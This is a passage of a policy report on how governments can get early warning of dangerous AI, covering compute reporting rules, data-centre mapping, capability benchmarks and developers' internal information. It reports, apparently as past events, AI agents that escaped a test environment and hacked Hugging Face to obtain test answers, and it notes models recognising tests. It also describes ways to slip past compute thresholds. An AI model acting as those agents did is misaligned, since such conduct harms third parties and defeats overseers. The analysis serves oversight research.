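So better information beforehand would probably have made the order narrower or shorter. Nobody outside the government can tell whether it would have made the order unnecessary, because the evidence remains secret. It would have made little difference if, as some suspected, the government's real aim was to punish Anthropic.

The order worked quickly because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled or could cut off. A similar order could not have recalled published weights.

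### Which harms a later response can repair

A late response allows more damage when the harm is growing. If an attack does the same amount of damage each day, taking twice as long to stop it doubles the damage. But if an attack spreads from computer to computer and the number of infected machines doubles daily, that number grows by a factor of 2ᵗ in *t* days. Stopping the attack after two and a half days, about as long as the agents spent inside Hugging Face, would limit the growth to a factor of about six. After nine days, the time OpenAI took to connect its agents to the hack, the number would have grown 512-fold.

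Some harm can be almost completely repaired. Hugging Face rebuilt its servers and replaced the credentials that the agents had taken. Companies that lost business in a hack can be compensated, and Anthropic's customers got their models back. For harms like these, the main reason to act earlier is that it is cheaper.

Other harms are permanent for the first victims, but reactive enforcement can still be worthwhile if it protects later ones. Nobody can make Hugging Face's copied code secret again, but the company can change the code. In the chatbot suits, where the harm is much graver, no settlement can bring back a person who died, but a court order or a change to the product might prevent further deaths.

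A response after an incident is least useful when one event does most of the damage or leaves the cause beyond the government's control. A government can't recall a pathogen that is spreading between people. Nor can it reliably retrieve the weights of a dangerous model once thieves have copied them, or stop a model that has set itself up on computers nobody has identified. If the courts still function afterward, a fine might deter another company from making the same mistake.

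The incidents of 2026 provide evidence about the first two groups. They show that companies and governments can contain a hack, repair the systems and change their rules within weeks or months. None of them tested whether anyone could contain an irreversible disaster. The delays still matter, because a company that needs nine days to recognise its own agents would probably not be much faster just because the stakes were higher.

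The agents' goals also helped keep the outcomes mild. OpenAI's agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and an observer quoted in Fortune found that they ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. UK AISI says that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. An attacker with the same abilities who wanted to destroy data would have had two and a half days inside Hugging Face to do it.

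## What compute records can reveal in advance

If a response after an incident may come too late, a government needs signs of danger that appear before anyone uses a model. The earliest signs are physical, because a developer has to gather tens of thousands of specialised chips in large buildings and supply them with as much electricity as a small city uses before it can train a frontier model.

Belfield thinks this makes compute unusually easy to oversee. Officials can detect it, count it and get much of the information from a few companies. They can't do this with research ideas, which people carry in their heads, or with data, which is easy to copy. Data centres may also become more conspicuous. Belfield expected that by 2030 a developer could carry out a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's in a data centre drawing 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people.

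### From chips to training runs

Officials can estimate the compute in a training run by multiplying four numbers:

*C = n × r × u × t*.

Here *n* is the number of chips, *r* is the most operations each can do per second, *u* is the share of that speed they reach, and *t* is the length of the run in seconds.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's widely used H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume they average 40% of their top speed. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. They reach 10²⁶ FLOP after about 29 days and about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP after 90 days.

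A cluster this size is hard to hide. The research group Epoch AI estimates the power and cost of data centres. The overheads in its *Methodology* imply that 100,000 H100s would need about 145 megawatts for the computers alone, or 175 to 200 megawatts with cooling and other losses. At Epoch's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, the site would cost about $5.5 billion.

The time needed for the run is less certain, because it depends on how the developer uses the chips.

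| Change to the example | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 29 days |
| The chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast | 14 days |
| The chips reach 30% of their top speed | 39 days |
| Half the chips serve customers instead | 58 days |
| The developer has only 10,000 chips | 289 days |

An overseer who knew only the number and type of a developer's chips could calculate an upper limit on what the developer could train by a given date. She could also rule out most other companies, which have far too few chips. But she couldn't tell whether the chips were training one large model, training a hundred small ones, or answering customers' questions, since developers can use the same site for all of these. She also couldn't tell whether a large run would produce a model that was better at hacking or one that was better at generating video.

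### The American reporting rule of 2024

Developers already know how much compute they plan to use, so the easiest way for a government to find out is to ask them. President Biden's 2023 executive order required the US Commerce Department to do so, and in January 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent AI companies a mandatory survey. That September, it proposed requiring regular reports.

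The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), had two thresholds. A company would have to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. It would also have to report a computing cluster that could do more than 10²⁰ operations a second, if the links between its machines carried more than 300 gigabits a second. The 100,000 chips in the example come exactly to the second threshold. (The bureau planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, with a much lower threshold of 10²³.)

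Every quarter, companies would email the bureau their plans for the next six months. The bureau would reply with questions about the model's security, who owned its weights and the results of safety tests, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau thought the rule would cover at most 15 companies.

Trade associations mainly objected to the work of reporting. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual reports. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2024), asked for reports once or twice a year, 60 days to answer questions, and a safer way than email to submit secrets. Both thought the bureau had underestimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. At $250 an hour, the bureau's estimate comes to about $83,000 per company. The earlier example assumed about twenty times as much, $1.6 million a year, which a frontier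 developer could still easily pay.

Others thought quarterly reports were too slow. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warned in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that they might miss rapid breakthroughs, and asked for extra reports between the regular ones. Suppose a developer sent its April notice on the 15th and decided on 20 April to start the 29-day run at once. The run would finish on 19 May, but the developer would first report it on 15 July and could wait until mid-August to answer questions. If notices were due only in April and October, with 60 days for answers, the bureau might not get the details until mid-December.

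The legal dispute was about the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information about industries that support national defence. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, said the rule abused that power. Charlie Bullock (2024) disagreed in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*. He acknowledged that the government had mostly used the power for one-off surveys, but found nothing in the Act that ruled out continuing ones.

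In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) read the Act more narrowly and doubt that it lets the government make a company hand over a model. This objection is weaker against the 2024 rule than against compulsory testing, because a compute report is closer to the books and records that the Act mentions.

No court had to decide the question, because President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 and the bureau never finalized the rule. Three days after the revocation, Trump told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind actions under the order that conflicted with his own AI policy, according to the Federal Register (2025). The June 2026 order on covered frontier models provides for a government review of up to 30 days, but HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that it expressly creates no mandatory licensing or clearance. As of early December 2026, no federal law required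 a developer to report a large training run in advance.

### The European notification duty

The European Union does require a notice, and its threshold is a tenth of the American one. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Article 52* of the Act, reproduced on a European Commission page, gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model passes the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will.

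The second trigger matters more for early warning. The 100,000 chips would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in under three days, so a notice sent two weeks later would arrive when the run to 10²⁶ was more than half finished. But developers budget compute in advance, so they will often know before training starts that the model will pass the threshold.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model isn't dangerous. Besides fines, the Commission's enforcement powers include corrective measures and, in serious cases, requests to withdraw or recall a model, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

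Unlike the American proposal, the European duty doesn't require companies to declare large clusters. It applies only to models on the European market. The Commission counts some internal uses, such as those essential to providing a service to other people, but a developer might train an experimental model for its own research without ever having to give notice.

In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone suggested that developers voluntarily report the compute, chips, location and cloud provider for a large training run, ideally at least a month before it starts. Developers would update the report during training and before release. Officials would learn more this way than from a single notice, but a company could decline to take part.

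### Checks that don't rely on the developer

A government that relies only on developers' reports will miss a company that lies or doesn't know it has to report. To look for such companies, it can compare the reports with information from data-centre operators, cloud providers and chip sellers.

The 2024 American rule, since dropped, would have required reports on data centres, but only from a few sites. A cluster of 10,000 chips could train a 10²⁶ FLOP model in less than ten months, yet it would have been far below the rule's threshold for clusters. Belfield would go further and give auditors anonymous records of how much the largest data centres are used. One idea is to send a cryptographic puzzle to random chips. A chip that doesn't solve it in time may be in use for an undeclared training run, and the test reveals nothing to the auditor about the content of the work.

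Many developers rent chips, so cloud providers could check their customers, much as banks do. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who train large models that might help with hacking. NetChoice (2024), a trade association, said the proposal could burden providers and stifle innovation. The department had not finalized the proposal when Biden left office.

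The proposal concerned foreign customers, so it would have revealed little about American developers. Large foreign customers might also have escaped notice. Renting 100,000 chips for 29 days at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $139 million, which no provider would overlook. But if the customer divided the work among ten providers, each would bill about $14 million and might not know about the other nine.

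Officials could also track the chips themselves. Chaudhry (2024), in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, proposed a registry of large collections of chips. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judged that governments already have the technology to track shipments through manufacturers and to count chips during inspections. They gave a low rating, which they reserve for technology without working prototypes, to secure features inside a chip that would report its location.

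One way to check a chip's location is to send it a coded message and time the reply. A signal can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the signal gets there and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. That might show that a chip sold to Texas is not in China, but it wouldn't show which company is using the chip or for what.

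American law uses chip location mainly to control exports. Under a May 2025 policy, a seller that knows its chips will train AI models may need a licence or face penalties, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*. The White House's AI Action Plan called for location checks, but in March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a broader draft rule that would have required approval to export AI chips anywhere, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). That rule could have given officials a record of legal chip exports worldwide, but not of chips that stayed in the United States.

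### What outsiders can work out from satellite images

Anyone can buy a satellite image of a data centre without the operator's permission. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, permits and company announcements, then looks for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse.

Cooling equipment is the most useful evidence of a data centre's computing capacity, because almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. The water flow given in a permit for the towers implied almost exactly the same number. Epoch uses the cooling capacity to estimate the power available to the computers. It then infers the likely type of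 chip from the owner's purchases and divides the available power by the power needed per chip to estimate the number of chips.

Epoch thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If it estimates 100,000 chips, the true number could easily be anywhere from 70,000 to 140,000, even if Epoch has identified the chip correctly. It made a larger mistake at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where it first applied its cooling-tower model to what turned out to be air-cooled condensers and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a single building. Some Amazon buildings house tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside.

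In November 2025, Epoch's map covered an estimated 15% of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026, Epoch put the figure at 46%, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Most of the mapped sites are in the United States, and sites below 100 megawatts are easier to miss. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would exceed that size, but one of 10,000 would use only about 20 megawatts.

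Images often don't show who is using a data centre, because AI developers rent space in other companies' buildings under secret contracts. A government could fill some of these gaps with electricity records. European energy law already requires most data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use each year, although those reports don't identify training runs. In the United States, the permits that Epoch relies on vary between local governments.

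### How thresholds lose their meaning

A compute threshold works only while a dangerous model needs a large training run. Epoch's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of running models, which can fall for reasons unrelated to training, such as cheaper chips. But if training compute fell at the same rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take less than 10²⁵ in 11 months, and its developer could stay below even the European threshold. At the slowest rate in *The Closing Window*, the same drop would take about two years.

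Officials can change a threshold, but they first have to decide what it is for. Belfield expects thresholds to rise so that they continue to cover only a few frontier systems. That makes sense if the aim is to learn about capabilities nobody has seen before. If the aim is to find every model that can help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient, and it will cover more companies every year.

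Even a rising threshold could give useful warning if the first company to reach a new capability did so with a large training run. Other developers could later reach the same capability with less compute, without reporting anything, but the first report would give a government some months to test the model and prepare for the others.

Compute that a developer uses after the main training run causes a different problem. The 2024 American rule counted later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, but it did not count the compute that a finished model, such as OpenAI's o1-mini, uses for reasoning when it answers a question.

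A training threshold also doesn't measure how many copies of a model are running. Suppose a model needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per word fragment, and the 100,000-chip cluster runs it at 10% of the chips' top speed. The cluster could produce 50 million fragments a second, enough for 500,000 agents working at 100 fragments a second each. If those agents were doing AI research or hacking, a report on the cluster would be more informative than the report on the training run.

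Developers can also spread training over several sites. Three clusters of 40,000 chips, joined by slower connections, would each have been below the American threshold for reporting clusters. Even if the slow connections cut the chips to 30% of their top speed, the three clusters together would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 32 days. The company would still have had to report the run, because the 10²⁶ threshold counted operations wherever they took place. But officials would have had no cluster reports to check the company's report against.

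A developer may need little compute if it starts from somebody else's model, for example by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. European guidelines count the original model's compute as well, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). That works well when a company distils its own model, but a company that uses a rival's model may not know how much compute the rival used.

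The rule for modified models is looser. A company that modifies another developer's model normally takes on the European duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the company could use another 2 × 10²⁵ without taking on these duties, although that is twice the amount that triggers a notice for a new model. The Commission set this threshold high to spare the many companies that make small changes, but for the largest models it also exempts large changes.

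### What the records would tell the minister

Compute records would be useful in the case of Larkfield, the invented developer that tripled its training compute. The analysts advising the minister on threats to the electricity grid could use the number of chips and the start date to estimate when Larkfield's run might finish. They could also list the few other companies with enough chips for a run that size and check whether Larkfield's report matched the power use at its data centre. The records would partly solve the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, because officials would know which company to question.

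But the records wouldn't show what the model could do or how well Larkfield was guarding it. In July 2026, officials with a perfect record of OpenAI's chips might have learned that a powerful new model existed, but not that its agents had found a way out of their test environment. The less compute a dangerous model needs, the more a government has to rely on tests of what models can do and on information from inside the companies.

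## Whether capability trends give usable warning

Compute records show which companies could train a powerful model, but officials need test results to learn what the models can do. In 2026, governments were surprised mainly by models' hacking abilities. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and kept it from the general public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Researchers had already been measuring AI progress for years, and officials could have followed many of their results for free.

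### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing models. A benchmark eventually stops being useful because the best models get almost everything right. Epoch AI therefore combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who took different exams.

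The method gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

*1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))*.

A model's expected score on a benchmark is 50% when the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and it rises towards 100% as the model improves. Epoch AI uses the scores to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

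Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising about 14 points a year for two years. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 169. Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 in November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described that score as above the trend before Astra.

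### METR's time horizon

METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete. It pays skilled people to do most of its tasks and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

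A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster. It doesn't cover every two-hour job because, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

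METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists time horizons of 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, 12.0 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview.

METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Estimates below 16 hours also depend on statistical choices. METR tried one correction that would cut the horizons of frontier models by about 30%, and it couldn't rule out a cut of anywhere from 0% to 60% (METR, 2026). Mythos therefore arrived when the best-known measure of what AI agents could do was running out of hard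 enough tasks.

In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. A model that always gave the right fragment a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 60% would have a loss of 0.51. Perplexity, a closely related measure, is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

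In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on part of its codebase that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of the data, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, about seven times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, the probability a model typically gave to the right fragment of code rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it.

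Developers can measure a model's loss before it has learned to act as an assistant. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says they can use this loss to forecast how strong the model will be after pretraining. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and he published the company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. An official with access to loss measurements could learn of a strong model months before customers did.

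But loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. At 14 points a year, that 22-point rise is more than a year and a half of progress. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. An official who watched only loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

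Companies also split text into fragments differently, so their loss figures aren't directly comparable. A developer could also make its loss look worse on purpose. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Developers have little reason to do this while officials use the figure only for information, but they would have a strong reason if a government used it to decide which models they could train.

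### Extending the line

A score of 174 would be five points above GPT-6 Astra's. At the index's rate of 14 points a year, an official would have expected a model to reach it in a little over four months. People were using GPT-6 Astra in September, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so the actual interval was roughly two months.

The five-point difference between the two scores is weak evidence that progress has sped up. If each score could be wrong by up to two points, the true difference could be anywhere from one point to nine. At the old pace, a gain in that range would take between one month and nearly eight.

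Fable 5.2 gives a better test because it came out 15 months after GPT-5, a longer interval. At 14 points a year, the best model should by then have scored about 167.5, but Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is 6.5 points higher. Extending the trend from GPT-5 would have put a score of 174 in about April 2027, five to six months after the actual release.

The time horizon gives a similar result over a shorter period. Opus 4.6 came about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In that time, a doubling every 3.5 months would have taken the horizon from 4.9 hours to 8.0, but METR measured 12.0.

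An error of half a year doesn't matter much to a government that is hiring experts or drafting a law, but it matters a great deal to a hospital network that needs to know whether to finish its repairs by June or December.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Several forecasts from recent years are specific enough to check. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, surveyed subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) compared earlier expectations with GPT-5's results. When tdo (2025) posted GPT-5's time horizon in *tdko's Shortform*, a reader compared it with AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) estimated Mythos's time horizon before METR published its own estimate.

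| Forecast | Made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, AI experts 8.6% | 2022 | It did in July 2025 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test: most experts said after 2030 | Winter 2024–25 | OpenAI's o3 did by April 2025 |
| AI 2027: 85% on a standard coding benchmark by the end of August 2025 | April 2025 | About 75% |
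| An eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, which Greenblatt had thought plausible | Earlier in 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre: fully automated, advanced cyberattacks unlikely before 2027 | May 2025 | OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 with no human directing them |
| Donahue: a 16-hour horizon for Mythos | 7 April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

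The errors go in both directions, so an official couldn't correct for them by assuming that experts are always too cautious. The virology forecast is the most worrying because it was wrong by at least five years about a dangerous skill that was only months away. The British forecast is harder to score because no criminal ran the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI had switched off some of the model's safeguards.

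People who expected fast progress in coding were only slightly too early. Opus 4.6 passed the eight-hour mark in February 2026, about six months after the date Greenblatt had considered. Anyone who dismissed such forecasts in August 2025 as wild exaggerations would have been badly wrong by the following spring.

Donahue's estimate was the most accurate, but his task was easier because he didn't have to predict when a model like Mythos would appear. He already had Mythos's scores on other benchmarks, and estimated its time horizon from the relationship between such scores and time horizons in 14 earlier reasoning models. It is also unclear whether he was exactly right, because METR could hardly distinguish a horizon of 16 hours from one of 30 on its scale.

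*METR Time Horizons* plotted three possible trends, including a slowdown in which doubling times return to seven months by the end of 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially in November. This is some evidence against a slowdown, but it doesn't establish how fast the time horizon was doubling.

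### Mythos and the Five Eyes warning

The American and British governments probably learned about Mythos from people who had seen it. Fortune reported on a leaked draft of Anthropic's announcement in late March. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, it said it had already been discussing the model's offensive and defensive hacking abilities with American officials. UK AISI published its tests of the model's hacking skills about a week later. METR says its evaluations usually take at least one to two weeks, so unless British officials worked much faster than METR, they had probably begun testing before the announcement.

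That suggests days or weeks of warning, and possibly more for the officials Anthropic spoke to. A few weeks would give a government time to tell power companies and banks to install urgent software updates, but would not give them time to replace old equipment.

In June, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued a public warning. *The AI shift in cyber risk* (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026) said that frontier models would exceed industry expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the agency heads wrote. They urged organisations to install security updates faster, disconnect systems that didn't need to be online, replace unsupported equipment and rehearse their response to a break-in.

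The statement came 11 weeks after the Mythos announcement, so the agencies were warning about the spread and effects of an ability that a model already had. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face 19 days later. This fits the warning's timescale, but the agencies were mainly concerned about malicious attackers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, links to Epoch data from the autumn suggesting that the number of cyber incidents had stayed flat since Fable 5's release.

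Neither fact settles whether the agencies were right. Their warning is hard to score because they gave no probability, named no kind of victim and didn't say what would count as the transformation they expected. Their advice was still sensible whatever happened. A warning that was easier to check later might have given, say, a 40% chance that AI agents would break into an operating hospital or power company without human help by the end of the year.

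### From general ability to a particular danger

A high score on Epoch's index shows that a model is generally capable, but not that it can hack a power company or help someone make a virus. The same rise in the index can also correspond to very different gains in two skills. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, which tests unusual machine-learning problems, have the same difficulty on the index. A model needs about 13 more points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 more on WeirdML. If scores rise by 14 points a year, that improvement would take about 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

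If a test of hacking behaved like ARC-AGI, officials would have less than a year between the first occasional successes and regular ones. They could make that estimate only if somebody had already built the test. Even then, a particular model might be better or worse at hacking than its general score implied.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the total. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic keeps a private version of the index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't comparable with the public ones. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that the two versions moved differently because Anthropic's has more coding and agent tasks, while advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. An official worried about hacking would learn more from Anthropic's version, but outsiders can't check it.

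High scores can also exaggerate what a model can do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the index's two highest-scoring models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, which is often possible in hacking because an attempt to enter a system either works or doesn't. A model could therefore become dangerously good at hacking while remaining a poor judge of research.

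Direct tests of a dangerous skill don't always give a clear answer either. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released models with extra protections in 2025 because of concerns about biological or other mass-casualty weapons. The companies could neither prove nor rule out that the models were dangerous. Models can also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, as METR's *Notes* record, so their test behaviour is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

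Once one model has a dangerous skill, it becomes easier to forecast when others will have it. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, scored about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. An official who saw what Mythos could do in April could have used that lag to plan for a downloadable equivalent in October or November. In November, Bogaart and colleagues reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, identifying the flaws from fixes that hadn't yet reached users. Such a forecast would have prepared a government for this kind of danger, though the result doesn't prove that GLM 5.3 matched Mythos.

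### Noticing a change early

An official can notice that progress has sped up without predicting a date, if she has a good record of past results and sees a new one that doesn't fit. Suppose the best models usually score within four points of the trend, and the pace doubles from 14 points a year to 28. After *t* years, the best model will be 14*t* points above the old trend line, so it will leave the usual range after 4/14 of a year, or about three and a half months. The official might want a second unusual result before raising an alarm, which would take longer if few companies were releasing models.

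In practice, outsiders have been much slower to detect accelerations. METR suggested in March 2025 that time horizons had begun to grow faster in 2024, but it had only six data points and didn't confirm the change until January 2026. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which OpenAI had introduced in September 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, includes a method for detecting sudden accelerations, but Epoch AI warns that the method looks for a single break, whereas a real change might be gradual.

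The break in the pretraining loss trend was reported late for a simpler reason, which is that the data wasn't public. The break came in February 2026, and METR described it in November, two days after OpenAI released the data. OpenAI could have seen it as each model finished pretraining, and a government that received those figures every month might have noticed it by late spring.

It would then have had to work out what the change meant. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and was now catching up, which people who followed the industry already knew. If so, the burst of progress might soon end, but it might continue if AI was speeding up the research. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, although he doubts it.

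A similar dispute concerns Anthropic. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The delay may only mean that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's released and unreleased models in several ways, and thought it fitted a large jump with Mythos followed by a moderate speed-up. METR had seen more evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

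A government would want to track each company separately, because a sudden improvement at one developer may not show in the industry's best score until that developer takes the lead. The government wouldn't have to know what caused the improvement before acting. A stronger OpenAI model was likely within months whether the company was catching up or AI was speeding up its research, so officials could have immediately asked to test it for hacking and biological skills.

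To get usable warning, governments would need access to a model before its release, since developers often use their strongest models internally first. METR's observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, and METR (2026) published them 47 days later, on 9 November. A government with the same access could have spent two weeks testing and still had almost five weeks to warn hospitals and power companies before the public learned the results.

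## How information inside AI companies reaches overseers

Officials can count a developer's chips from outside and read its benchmark scores after a release. But much of the information they want sooner stays inside the company until the company volunteers it, an official demands it under a law, or an employee speaks up.

### What only the developer knows

Five kinds of inside information matter most to an overseer:

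- What an unreleased model can do, sometimes months before customers try it.
- How the company uses its models internally, and how much of their work people check.
- Near misses, such as the forbidden internet access that OpenAI staff noticed more than six weeks before the company's agents entered Hugging Face.
- Security failures. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details of its technology. Executives told the staff and the board, but the public learned of it only from the New York Times in July 2024.
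- Departures from the company's own safety policy. In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had approved the test. A former OpenAI employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, revealed this two years later.

A developer that wants to release a model has some reason to show it to officials first, because a surprised government might block the release. It has much less reason to report that its managers skipped a safety review. Voluntary arrangements should therefore work better for information about models than for information about the company's conduct.

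### Executive Order 14409

The main American arrangement for government access to AI models before release is voluntary. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to set it up. The agencies had to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, set the score at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and design a framework for developers to share such models.

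The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting CISA and several White House officials. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. CISA's other tasks include helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. The NSA therefore has the largest role in judging whether a model is dangerous, and the Treasury and CISA are better placed to help potential victims.

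Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that a company can't opt out of the NSA's assessment but can refuse to hand over the model. The NSA can't run its benchmark on a model it doesn't have, so the developer's consent still matters a great deal for unreleased models.

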